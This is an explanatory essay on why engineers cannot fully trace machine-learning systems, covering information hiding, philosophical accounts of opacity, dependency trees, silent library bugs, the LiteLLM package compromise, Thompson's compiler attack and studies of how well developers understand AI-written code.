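# Black boxes in machine learning: why software engineers cannot fully trace what reused code and models do

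## What engineers mean by a black box

In engineering, a black box is a part that someone knows by its inputs and outputs, but whose inner workings they ignore, cannot see or do not understand. Engineers use the term for transistors and engines as well as programs. It has become a common complaint about machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules written by a programmer. People can see what went in and what came out, but often nobody can explain why. Software engineers who build AI products encounter several kinds of black box because they assemble those products largely from parts that other people made.

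### A refused loan

In this invented example, a small lender runs an online service that screens loan applications. The service rejects an applicant, she asks why, and her question goes to one of the lender's engineers.

The applicant had filled in a form and uploaded a bank statement. The lender's own code, some of which an AI coding tool drafted, turned these into tidy text. To interpret the dates on the statement, that code called a library, which is code that other people wrote and that a program uses through a published interface. The interface lists the calls the library accepts and what each one returns. The service needs the date library to run, so the library is a dependency of the service. The date library in turn needs a time-zone library, which is an indirect dependency that nobody at the lender chose.

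The text then went to a model, which returned a score between 0 and 1 for the chance of repayment. The applicant scored 0.54, and a line in the lender's code refuses anyone below 0.60.

The lender downloaded a pre-trained model, which another company had trained and offers for reuse. Some companies instead sell such models as a paid service. The model in this invented case has seven billion weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's outputs. The lender's engineers then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use, here 8,000 old loan files. Running the finished model on a new application to get a score is called inference.

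Tracing the refusal means answering three questions about it:

1. Which parts ran?
2. How did they compute the result?
3. Where did that behaviour come from?

For the line containing the 0.60, the engineer can answer all three questions quickly. The log shows that the line ran, the comparison is easy to read, and the change history shows which colleague picked the number. The 0.54 is harder to explain because she can show that the model ran, and which version, but not how it turned a page of bank transactions into that number. To answer the third question, she has to trace the model back through 8,000 loan files to training data that another company collected. For this she depends on provenance, the record of where a component came from and what people did to it, and for most of her components that record has little detail.

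The people asking also want different things. Researchers who study how a model's internal computation produces its outputs work on interpretability. The applicant instead wants reasons she can understand and act on. Explainability is the capacity to give a person such reasons. A court or a regulator may want accountability, which is an actor's duty to explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question, judge and sanction it. Opacity is the general word for any barrier that keeps a given person from knowing or understanding how a system works.

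### Why engineers close boxes on purpose

Some of this opacity is good engineering. Parnas (1972) makes the classic argument for it in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, using the example of a program that a good programmer could finish in a week or two. The program takes lines of text, makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

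Parnas divided this program into modules in two ways. The first follows the flowchart, with separate modules for input, shifting, alphabetizing and output. Several of these modules work directly on the same text in memory, where characters are packed four to a machine word. A programmer who wants to change the packing has to change every module.

In the second way of dividing the program, a single line-storage module handles the text, and the other modules access the text by calling it. The call CHAR(r,w,c) returns the cth character of the wth word in the rth line, so CHAR(3,2,1) gives the first letter of the second word of the third line. The calling code cannot detect how the text is stored and does not depend on it, so a programmer can replace the storage scheme without changing the rest of the program.

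Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision behind an interface "chosen to reveal as little as possible about its inner workings". He was strict about it: when he noticed that his own circular-shift module fixed the order of the shifts, which its callers did not need, he classed that as a design error. He expected separate groups to start work sooner, since they would have to agree only on function names and parameters. He also expected the program to be easier to understand. With the first cut, someone reading the output module has to know something about the three modules before it. (He offered this last point as his subjective judgment, and the evidence he mentions for the second cut is its successful use in a class project.)

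Hiding a module's details was supposed to help people understand the system, and mostly it does. The lender's engineer can keep the loan service in her head because she does not have to keep the date library there too. But hidden details make it harder to trace what the system did. In some versions of Parnas's program, the line-storage module used another module, a symbol table, which was invisible to the rest of the system. This was an indirect dependency, decades before programmers downloaded them. Parnas also saw that calls between modules slowed the program, and proposed that an assembler insert the routines straight into the code. The boundaries between modules might then disappear from the running program, and programmers would need a map from what ran back to what they wrote, so even finding out which parts ran can take some work.

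The sociologist Bruno Latour described a social version of the same process. He wrote that technical work is "made invisible by its own success" because once a machine runs well, people pay attention to its inputs and outputs and stop thinking about what happens in between. Nobody at the lender has opened the date library because they have never had a reason to.

### Closed boxes and unreadable ones

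The date library and the model are both black boxes to the engineer. They would respond very differently to a free afternoon.

The library's source code is public and a competent reader could follow it, but the engineer and her colleagues have chosen to spend their time elsewhere. She also has full access to the model. The file is on her disk, she can print any weight, and with enough patience she could repeat every multiplication that led to 0.54. She would still not know why this applicant scored below the cutoff, since the weights have no labels and no single weight stands for a reason. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) explains the difference using terms from the philosopher John Zerilli. Any working model is tractable, meaning that a computer can run it, but it can be tractable without being intelligible to anyone.

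Designers have full access to a network's training, but that may not be enough to understand how it learns. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, where we do not know which real-world patterns the trained network encodes, from learning opacity, where we do not understand how training produced that network. The paper treats training as a dynamical system in which the weights are the state, the update algorithm changes that state step by step, and the training data are the environment. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update affects the next, and the path depends on the data. Training without these properties would be a fundamentally different way of learning, so the paper concludes that some opacity "may" be irreducible. This conclusion is rightly tentative, because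 the argument is conceptual and relies on an analogy with complex systems in the natural sciences. If it holds, even a complete archive of the training run would leave part of the third tracing question open.

A model can be both closed and unreadable. If the lender had rented its model as a paid service, the provider would hold the weights and the engineer could not inspect them. If the provider then handed over the file, the engineer could open it but still could not read how the model works.

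Philosophers draw a similar distinction. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) defines a process as opaque to a person who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of its justification. An engineer lacks access to a closed box and can't survey an unreadable one. Taken literally, though, the definition requires both conditions, so it excludes a downloaded model, to which the engineer has full access. "Or" would be better than "and" because it would cover both kinds of box.

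Ordinary code can also become opaque over time. Large climate models, for example, accumulate kludges, local fixes that work for no principled reason, until people can read any line but nobody can follow the whole program. The philosopher Julian Newman has responded that this kind of opacity is a symptom of poor software practice, and that well-architected software is not opaque. He may well be right about the lender's own code, but it is hard to see how good architecture could make a model with seven billion weights less opaque.

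### Opaque to whom, and why

Much of the philosophical discussion starts from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations in science. In a 2004 book, he called simulations epistemically opaque because most of their steps are not "open to direct inspection and verification". In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he gave the definition that later writers often quote: a process is opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know at t all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to X if X, given X's nature, could not possibly know them all. Humphreys did not define "element". *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) suggests that an element is a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a momentary state of the system along the way.

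The X and the t are useful additions because they make opacity relative to a person and a time. The date library can be opaque to the engineer on Monday and transparent to her on Wednesday, once she has read it, and it may never have been opaque to the person who maintains it. The model will be just as opaque to her on Wednesday. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, restates the idea in terms of a decision-maker or responsible agent who cannot survey the steps in a timely manner. An explanation that takes a year to produce is of little use to a lender that owes someone a reply.

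Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, shows why slowing a process down until a human could examine each step would not make it transparent, contrary to another of Humphreys's suggestions. Even a trivial sum runs too fast to watch, but anyone can check the code and logs afterwards, so speed is not the obstacle. Size is an obstacle, because stepping through a long program could take more than a lifetime. Even a reader who finished might not understand how the steps together produced the result. An applicant given a printout of every multiplication behind the 0.54 would have a perfect trace of the calculation but would learn nothing from it.

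Others think Humphreys attributes too much of the problem to the observer. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations. Beisbart (2021) defines opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. Treating opacity as a property of the method seems more natural for the model, because it is odd to attribute the failure to readers if even the most skilled readers fail.

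Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), identified three causes of opacity: a company or state keeps the workings secret, the observer lacks the technical skill to read them, or mathematical optimization in a great many dimensions does not match human-scale reasoning. The loan applicant faces all three. The lender does not show her its code, and she could not read the code if it did. A firm's insiders may also use a model's opacity to defend a biased result against outsiders, a critique that Lo (2022) takes up in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*. The engineer has the skill, and the lender keeps nothing secret from her, so she faces only the mismatch. Disclosure and education could address secrecy and lack of skill, but they would not resolve this mismatch.

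Burrell was writing about learning algorithms, and her scheme has no obvious place for the date library, which is a black box simply because a capable engineer has not read its code. No one conceals the code, the engineer knows the language, and the library uses no machine learning.

### Which knowledge is missing

Creel sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what can still be opaque to skilled people. Her answer divides transparency by the thing known:

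- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or general procedure, the program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code brings that procedure about.
- Run transparency is knowing the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

A person can have any one of these without the others. Someone may know exactly what calculation a program is meant to perform and be wrong about how the code performs it. In Creel's example, a built-in Python function for integration may accept a kind of data that the programmer did not have in mind and return a number without doing the calculation she expected. Such errors can go unnoticed in popular software. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Other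 faults are not in the code. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, for example, and only knowledge of the particular run will reveal the change.

For the loan service, run transparency comes close to the first tracing question, and the engineer can get most of it by saving the input and recording the version of every part. Functional and structural transparency divide the second question between them. Creel points out that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. The engineer can look up the first in a textbook, but she does not know what the second is, even though it produced the applicant's 0.54.

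The third question fits Creel's three kinds of transparency less well, because none of them covers who wrote a library or who changed it last month. She does count knowledge of how people collected the input data as run transparency. Her example is the risk scores that American courts use in sentencing, which can draw on numbers of past arrests and so carry over any racial skew in who gets arrested.

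### Eight sources, and where the libraries go

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that earlier accounts of opacity each cover only some of its causes and rarely include guidance for practitioners. They treat opacity as any barrier to knowledge or understanding of a system, and list eight sources, each with suggested remedies. They place two in the system's architecture, three in what the analyst lacks, and three in the social arrangements around the software.

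| Group | Source | In the invented loan service | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | Seven billion interacting weights | Simplify the system, or explain only the relevant part |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | A pattern in the model that lowers scores and matches no term in banking | Map such patterns to human concepts, or choose a readable model from the start |
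| Analytical | Missing skills and background knowledge | The applicant cannot read code | Education, or explanations made for her |
| Analytical | Missing tools | The team has nothing that shows which transactions moved the score | Build or obtain the tool |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | The engineer has two days to reply | More time or money, or a less demanding model |
| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | The date library | Pool expertise, or defer to experts |
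| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | The author of an old import script has left | Reverse-engineer, document or replace it |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | The model's maker does not publish its training data | Law, reverse engineering, open-source software, whistle-blowing |

Foreign representation is similar to what Humphreys later called "representational opacity" in neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that he used the term because the features a network builds for itself may not match any concept that people have a word for.

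The date library belongs in the row for epistemic dependence. Complex systems exceed what one person can build or understand, so people rely on the work of others that they cannot fully assess. Mann and colleagues give the example of programmers who use external libraries "they treat as black boxes". On this account, a library's opacity comes from how people divide up work, while the model's comes from how it is built. An engineer could in principle acquire all the missing expertise, but in practice she has no time, and Mann and colleagues allow that this source of opacity may have to be accepted as a "necessary evil".

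Mann and colleagues also sketch a procedure for finding out which source of opacity is at work. The first step is to ask whether somebody is concealing the system. If nobody is, the next is to ask whether the relevant experts also find it opaque. If the experts understand it, laypeople probably lack skills, knowledge or tools. If they don't, the cause is something like complexity, foreign representation or dependence. Mann and colleagues present the procedure as a starting point that still needs validating with practitioners, and the loan service shows one place where it needs work. The model is easy to classify, because its weights are visible and experts still cannot read them, so the cause is architectural. The date library could be classified either way, depending on whether the relevant expert is the maintainer, who knows the code well, or the engineer at the lender, who could read it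 but never has.

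## Library code that nobody on the team has read

In the invented loan service, a single line of code, such as `import datelib`, imported the date library. Several choices determined which code that line caused to run on the applicant's bank statement, and the engineer made only the first.

### From one import line to running code

The import line names a module. For it to work, someone must first install the package that contains the module, usually with pip, Python's standard installer. pip looks up the package by name on PyPI, the Python Package Index, a public registry where anyone can upload code. The package and module can have different names, as when a programmer installs `scikit-learn` but imports it as `sklearn`.

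Next, pip chooses a version. If the engineer has pinned the package to an exact version, pip fetches that one. Otherwise it normally takes the newest version compatible with the rest of the project, so the same command can fetch different code on different days.

Each package comes with a list of the other packages it needs. pip reads the list, fetches those packages, reads their lists, and repeats this until nothing is missing. The lender got the time-zone library this way.

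The files that pip downloads may differ from the code on the project's public page. Developers usually write code in a repository on a site such as GitHub, then build a package from it and upload the package to a registry. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, compared packages with their repositories for the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, including PyPI. In 20.1% of the updates they analyzed, the package contained at least one file that was absent from the repository. Some of these files had an innocent explanation, such as being generated by a program during packaging, but someone who had read the whole repository would still not have read them.

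Many Python packages also contain parts written in a faster language such as C, which the developers compiled into machine instructions before uploading the package. When the program imports a module, Python finds it on disk, runs it, and has the operating system load any compiled files. The engineer can read the Python files in a text editor, but she would see only bytes if she opened the compiled ones.

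PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks, has its own compiler, torch.compile, which works while the program is running. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two components. The first analyzes the Python program and records its mathematical operations as a graph. The second optimizes the graph and translates it into lower-level code, which ordinary compilers then turn into instructions for the processor or graphics chip. If the lender's service uses torch.compile, some of the code that computed the 0.54 did not exist until the service ran, so nobody could have read it before then.

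### How much code arrives

In 2019 Markus Zimmermann and colleagues measured npm, the main JavaScript package registry, and found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. *PyPitfall* (2025) covers 378,573 packages on PyPI, which have an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 indirect ones. The indirect count includes repeats of the same package within a dependency tree, so the number of distinct packages is lower. Most dependency trees are shallow, but a few are 23 levels deep.

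AI systems can be much larger. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) presents a reference system of 48 open-source projects, all with documented production use, that covers every stage from collecting data to serving a model. The projects declare 4,664 packages, which resolve to 11,508 when indirect dependencies are included. The total is about 392 million lines of code, of which about 82.6 million belong to the 48 projects themselves, so dependencies add nearly four lines for each line in the projects an operator chose. This is an undercount, because it omits graphics drivers and the indirect dependencies of projects written in C or C++. A small lender, though, would use only a few of the 48 projects.

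An engineer can use the procedure in *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) to measure how much third-party code her service depends on. She installs the service's dependencies into an empty environment, then counts the packages, the lines of Python and the separate maintainer accounts behind them. An attacker could get in through any of those accounts.

Suppose she finds 200 packages of 10,000 lines each (these numbers are invented too). That makes 2,000,000 lines. If she reads 200 lines an hour, she needs

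2,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000 hours,

or about five years of full-time work, and by then most of the packages will have changed. At the same speed, the 392 million lines in the reference system would take one reader almost a thousand years.

A second sum with invented numbers shows why she might want to read the code anyway. Let each package have a 0.1% chance of compromise in a given year, independent of the others. A single package then gets through the year safely with probability 0.999, and all 200 do so with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, which is about 0.82. The chance that at least one of them goes bad is

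1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

So a risk that looks negligible for any one package is close to one in five for the whole tree. This assumes that compromises are independent, which is doubtful because one maintainer may look after several packages and one stolen password may open several accounts. If compromises cluster, the chance of at least one in a year falls below 18%, but a year with any is more likely to have several.

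### How developers choose libraries

Developers cannot read all the code they reuse, so they choose libraries by other criteria. According to *A Survey for What Developers Require in AI-powered Tools* (2025), they look at a library's popularity, documentation, maintenance and community support, and companies have made little use of formal selection methods. *Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics* (2023) summarizes earlier research with similar results. In one study, 28 developers said in interviews that they considered how much they trusted a package's developers, how active the project was and how many people used it. In another, 25 practitioners preferred libraries that are safe and do not bring in too many further packages. A survey cited in *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022) found instead that developers generally applied no rationale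 and took any package that did the job.

A package's security is hard to judge from outside. The people interviewed for *TrustSECO* (2021) agreed that a package should be secure, but they mentioned no clear way to determine whether it is. Some valued open source code because a quick scan, though much less thorough than reading the code, gives an impression of its quality.

Most of this evidence is self-reported, and developers are more likely to overstate their diligence than understate it. It does suggest that they rely heavily on each other, trusting a popular library because they assume somebody else has read it. Imtiaz and Williams tested part of that assumption by measuring how much of the changed code in each update had been reviewed by someone other than its author. Typically only some of it had, and just 9.0% of the packages had full review for every update in the sample. *Trusting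 code in the wild* (2024) gives a comparable figure for popular packages in the programming language Rust, where a second developer had reviewed 53% of the changes over two years. Both studies looked for reviews on GitHub and would miss any done elsewhere. Even so, one would expect the 1,000 most downloaded packages in a registry to have the most readers.

### Results that change without an error message

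Part of the problem with unread code is that a library can change a program's results without causing an error. The simplest way is through a default value, which the library uses when the caller leaves out a setting. If the maintainers change a default, the unchanged calling code still runs. Suppose a new version of the lender's date library reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March, where the old one read 3 April. The service would raise no error, but it would put some of the applicant's transactions in the wrong month and pass the tidy text to the model, which would return a score as usual.

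*Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries* (Montandon, Silva and colleagues, 2024) documents a case in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. One of the library's classifiers, SVC, has 14 settings. One of them, gamma, controls how far the influence of a single training example reaches, and the maintainers changed its default formula in version 0.22. Montandon and colleagues wrote a short script that leaves gamma at its default and trains SVC to sort 18,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The script's accuracy was 0.05 with version 0.21, which is what random guessing would achieve, and 0.82 with version 0.22.

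The new default was much better in that example, but a lender that had set its cutoff using the old scores could still have started refusing different people after a routine update.

Montandon and colleagues found 93 changed defaults in three data libraries, 77 of them in scikit-learn and the rest in NumPy and Pandas. They judged 35% of the scikit-learn programs they examined to be exposed to at least one of these changes, but did not show that all of those programs gave wrong results. They also cite a finding that fewer than 14% of public notebooks, the documents in which data scientists mix code with results, come with a file declaring their dependencies. Without that file, it can be hard to tell later which defaults applied.

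Maintainers usually announce such changes. In scikit-learn's release notes, *Version 1.9*, they warn that one data transformation now uses code from another library, so its results may differ slightly in edge cases. They also mention a new dependency and a default they plan to change in a few releases. An engineer who read the notes for all 200 packages might have little time for other work. Automated tests take less time, but *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the research, points out that tests reveal a change only if they exercise the affected behaviour. The lender, for example, would need a test that includes an ambiguous date.

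Some silent changes are bugs that no release note announces. For *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a widely used interface to the TensorFlow library, and identified 77 reproducible bugs that caused wrong behaviour without a crash or error message. In one report, a user trained a tiny model to choose between two answers, and it reached 100% accuracy. When the user saved the model and immediately reloaded it, accuracy fell to 50%, which is no better than chance.

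These faults have not gone away. Li and colleagues examined 296 high-priority bug reports that PyTorch users filed between April 2024 and April 2025, and about 19% of them concerned wrong outputs from torch.compile. One such bug stopped OLMo, a large language model, from training properly. When Li and colleagues tried five existing testing techniques on a benchmark of these bugs, the five together caught only 33.8%. Li and colleagues then built a testing tool of their own and found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed or fixed. Libraries for training models across many chips have similar trouble, and the tool in *TTrace* (2025) turned up three new silent bugs in stable releases of two NVIDIA libraries. (A compiler fault at Anthropic belongs to the later section on the software around a model.)

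A wrong number is harder to spot than a crash because it can look just like a correct one. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test can catch every silent bug, because what counts as correct depends on the function, the input and the context. The problem is worse for the loan service because nobody at the lender knows what the applicant's score should have been.

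People may also look for a fault in the wrong place. *torchtest2* (2026) introduces a tool that checks PyTorch models before training, and its evaluation includes a public collection of 18 silent training errors. The tool could not detect 15 of them because they lay in the code around the model, for instance in the transfer of data between chips. The sample is small, but it suggests that an engineer trying to explain the 0.54 could spend weeks on the model's weights when the fault is in a library.

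### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it on PyPI that contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy, which exposed a token for publishing to PyPI. The malicious code ran on installation, even if the victim's program never imported LiteLLM.

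According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the project's GitHub repository contained no malicious code. The attackers appear to have bypassed the release process and uploaded their versions directly to the registry, so an engineer who had read every line of the public source would have found nothing wrong. The attack also put at risk anyone whose project used another package that pulled in LiteLLM as an unpinned indirect dependency, and they might not have known they were using it.

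LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the registry and breaks the time down into steps. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads in that window, but many downloads are automated, so this is not a count of victims. By comparing the number with LiteLLM's normal traffic, PyPI estimated that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs were fetching whatever version was newest.

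Attackers can hide malicious code in model files too, a danger that belongs with the later section on building on other people's models.

### Thompson's compiler

Suppose an engineer checks that a package matches its source and then reads all of the source. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that she would still not know what the compiled program does.

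His argument uses the fact that a compiler is itself a program, and that developers normally compile each new version of it with the previous one. Thompson described an attack in three steps:

1. He changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
2. He adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes into that new version.
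3. He compiles this doctored compiler once, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But the installed compiler still contains both tricks, and it will put them into every compiler that anyone builds with it from the clean source. The login program still accepts the secret password, and reading the source code will not reveal why. Thompson added that the same kind of trick could be hidden at a lower level, in an assembler or even in the hardware's microcode.

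David A. Wheeler showed in the 2000s how to test a suspect compiler using a second, unrelated one. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden code and its build always gives the same output, the file from this second round should match it bit for bit. The test can miss the trick if both compilers carry it, though that would be very hard for an attacker to arrange. Even when the test works, it does so by comparing compiled files, so Thompson was right that reading the source is not enough.

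### What the remedies catch

Engineers have several tools for these problems. The misread date, the LiteLLM upload and Thompson's compiler are good test cases, because the tools don't all fail on the same ones.

A debugger pauses a running program and lets the engineer step through it line by line, watching the values change. This works very well for the misread date. She pauses the service where it calls the date library, steps into the library, and sees "03/04/2026" become 4 March. But she has to suspect the dates first, because no error message points to them. Stepping is also much harder in compiled code without its source, or in code that torch.compile has rearranged.

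Pinning keeps unwanted changes out. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the package file does. With a lock file, the date library keeps its old default until somebody at the lender decides to update it. The LiteLLM attack did not affect customers who used the ready-to-run copy of LiteLLM's gateway software, because that copy has pinned dependencies.

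But pinning also keeps old faults in. *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (2017) covered more than 4,600 GitHub projects and found that 81.5% still had outdated dependencies. In its survey of developers whose projects had vulnerable dependencies, 69% said they had not known about them. PyPI also suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. LiteLLM's bad versions were available for less than three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept them out. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the team makes an exception for them, and it only works if somebody else installs new releases early and notices the problem.

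A reproducible build always turns the same source into exactly the same file, so an outsider can check a package against its source by repeating the build and comparing hashes. A mismatch is a sign of tampering. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai article on the LiteLLM attack, warns about this kind of mismatch between public source and distributed package. After the attack, LiteLLM's team compared the contents of its earlier releases with the repository. A reproducible build would not help with the misread date, because the new default is in the source and the hashes would match. It also would not expose Thompson's trick if everyone rebuilt with the same doctored compiler. The method does not extend to trained models because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights.

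A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product, usually with their versions and suppliers. It is most useful just after an attack. LiteLLM published scripts that search a company's build logs for the two bad versions, but a firm with an up-to-date list for each of its products could have looked them up there. (Some laws now put duties on firms for their third-party components, which the section on the law covers.) However, the list doesn't describe what the components do. If the lender updated its date library, the bill of materials would record the new version number but not the change that turned April into March. Cesarano and Monperrus similarly criticize bills of materials for AI for describing individual items without connecting them into a graph that would let someone trace a problem to its source.

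Library code is still not opaque in the way that a model is. If a date looks wrong, the engineer can find the library's version in the lock file, follow the date through the code with a debugger, and look in the change history to see who altered the default and why. She might answer all three tracing questions in an afternoon because she knows what to look for. Checking everything in advance would take 10,000 hours, plus the work of matching packages to their sources and testing the compilers. Very few teams are likely to do that, given that up to half of LiteLLM's installs did not even specify a version.

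## Code written by AI tools

In the hypothetical loan service, the date library came from outside the company. An AI coding tool drafted much of the code that turned the applicant's bank statement into tidy text, though that code is in the lender's own repository alongside functions that colleagues wrote by hand. A developer describes a task to such a tool in ordinary language, and the tool generates code. With a chatbot, the developer copies the code into the project, while a coding agent edits the project's files directly and can also run the tests.

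In this invented example, one of the drafted functions removes duplicate transactions. Banks sometimes list a payment twice, so the function deletes any transaction with the same date and amount as an earlier one. The applicant cleans houses, and two of her clients paid her the same amount on the same Friday. The function deleted one of the payments, so the model scored her on less income than she earned.

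Once the engineer suspects this function, she can use a debugger to watch it drop the second payment, as she could with the misread date. Finding out where the rule came from is harder, because nobody at the lender decided that two equal payments on one day are the same payment. The change history shows which colleague added the function, but he had only asked the tool to clean up the statement, and he doesn't remember reading the rule.

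If the fault were in a library, the engineer could write to the maintainer or search for other users with the same problem. This function has no outside maintainer, and the lender is its only user, so she also can't judge it by popularity or the other signs that developers use to vet libraries. If a colleague had written the function by hand, she could ask him why he wrote it that way. She can ask the AI tool, but unless somebody saved the original conversation, its answer will be a guess based on the code.

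In other ways, this code is easier to deal with than a library. The team can change it at any time, it has no compiled parts that they cannot read, and no outsider can publish a new version of it.

### How much code AI tools write

The largest figures for the share of code written by AI come from AI companies. *Cloud Next ‘26*, a post by Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026), put the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 75% in April 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives earlier figures of 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, and says that, according to Google, human developers review the code. Anthropic said in a June 2026 post, *When AI builds itself*, that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

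Both companies sell coding tools, and shares like these depend on what a company counts as AI-written. A company might or might not count a line that a developer accepted from autocomplete and then rewrote. Outside researchers can see much less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI use in the open-source repositories of 224 organizations that work on AI. By the end of the period it covered, 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before merging) showed such traces. That figure is a minimum, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

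### What developers understand of it

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial that Anthropic ran on how AI help affects learning. In the trial, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes for two short exercises with Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant that could produce the full, correct code on request, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

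According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%, although both it and Anthropic state 17%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

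Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work, so more capable developers may have asked more questions.

The quiz covered the library, whereas Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested people on code they had just produced themselves. Their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with a chatbot. For a third method, they saw only a description of the task. The experimenters then planted four faults in each participant's two methods and five in a ready-made version of the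 third, and asked the participants to find them.

| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault | Average time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 24 min 41 s |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds | 14 min 31 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | – |

Participants understood the code they had produced with AI less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. They also saved ten minutes of writing and lost only a few seconds per fault, which looks like a good trade-off. It may not hold for larger systems, because the methods were short and the participants had only just finished them. They said they had found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code by remembering the original, against 34% for the AI-assisted code. Those memories would fade over a few months, so the gap could shrink as well as grow. The chatbot was also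 fairly weak, and when the experimenters tried it, it never solved one of the tasks at the first attempt. A better tool would have given people less reason to read its code. Even with this one, ten participants admitted to checking the code only superficially, including one who stopped once the tests passed and left any problems for later.

The loss of understanding looks larger when an agent writes the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files. The rest had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did substantially worse on 12 questions about what was in their own code and how it worked.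 Both groups then extended their games with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent users started this task with better code but did not do much better on it, apparently because they were unfamiliar with that code.

Other evidence is more limited. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which developers said that with AI they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do and less often step through it with a debugger. They saw practically no change in how much they find and fix bugs. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 developers in which AI made no major difference to comprehension. All the experiments are small, and most rely partly or wholly on students. None examined whether developers could explain AI-written code months after merging it at work.

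### What happens to review

A reviewer might understand a change that its author doesn't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

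The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

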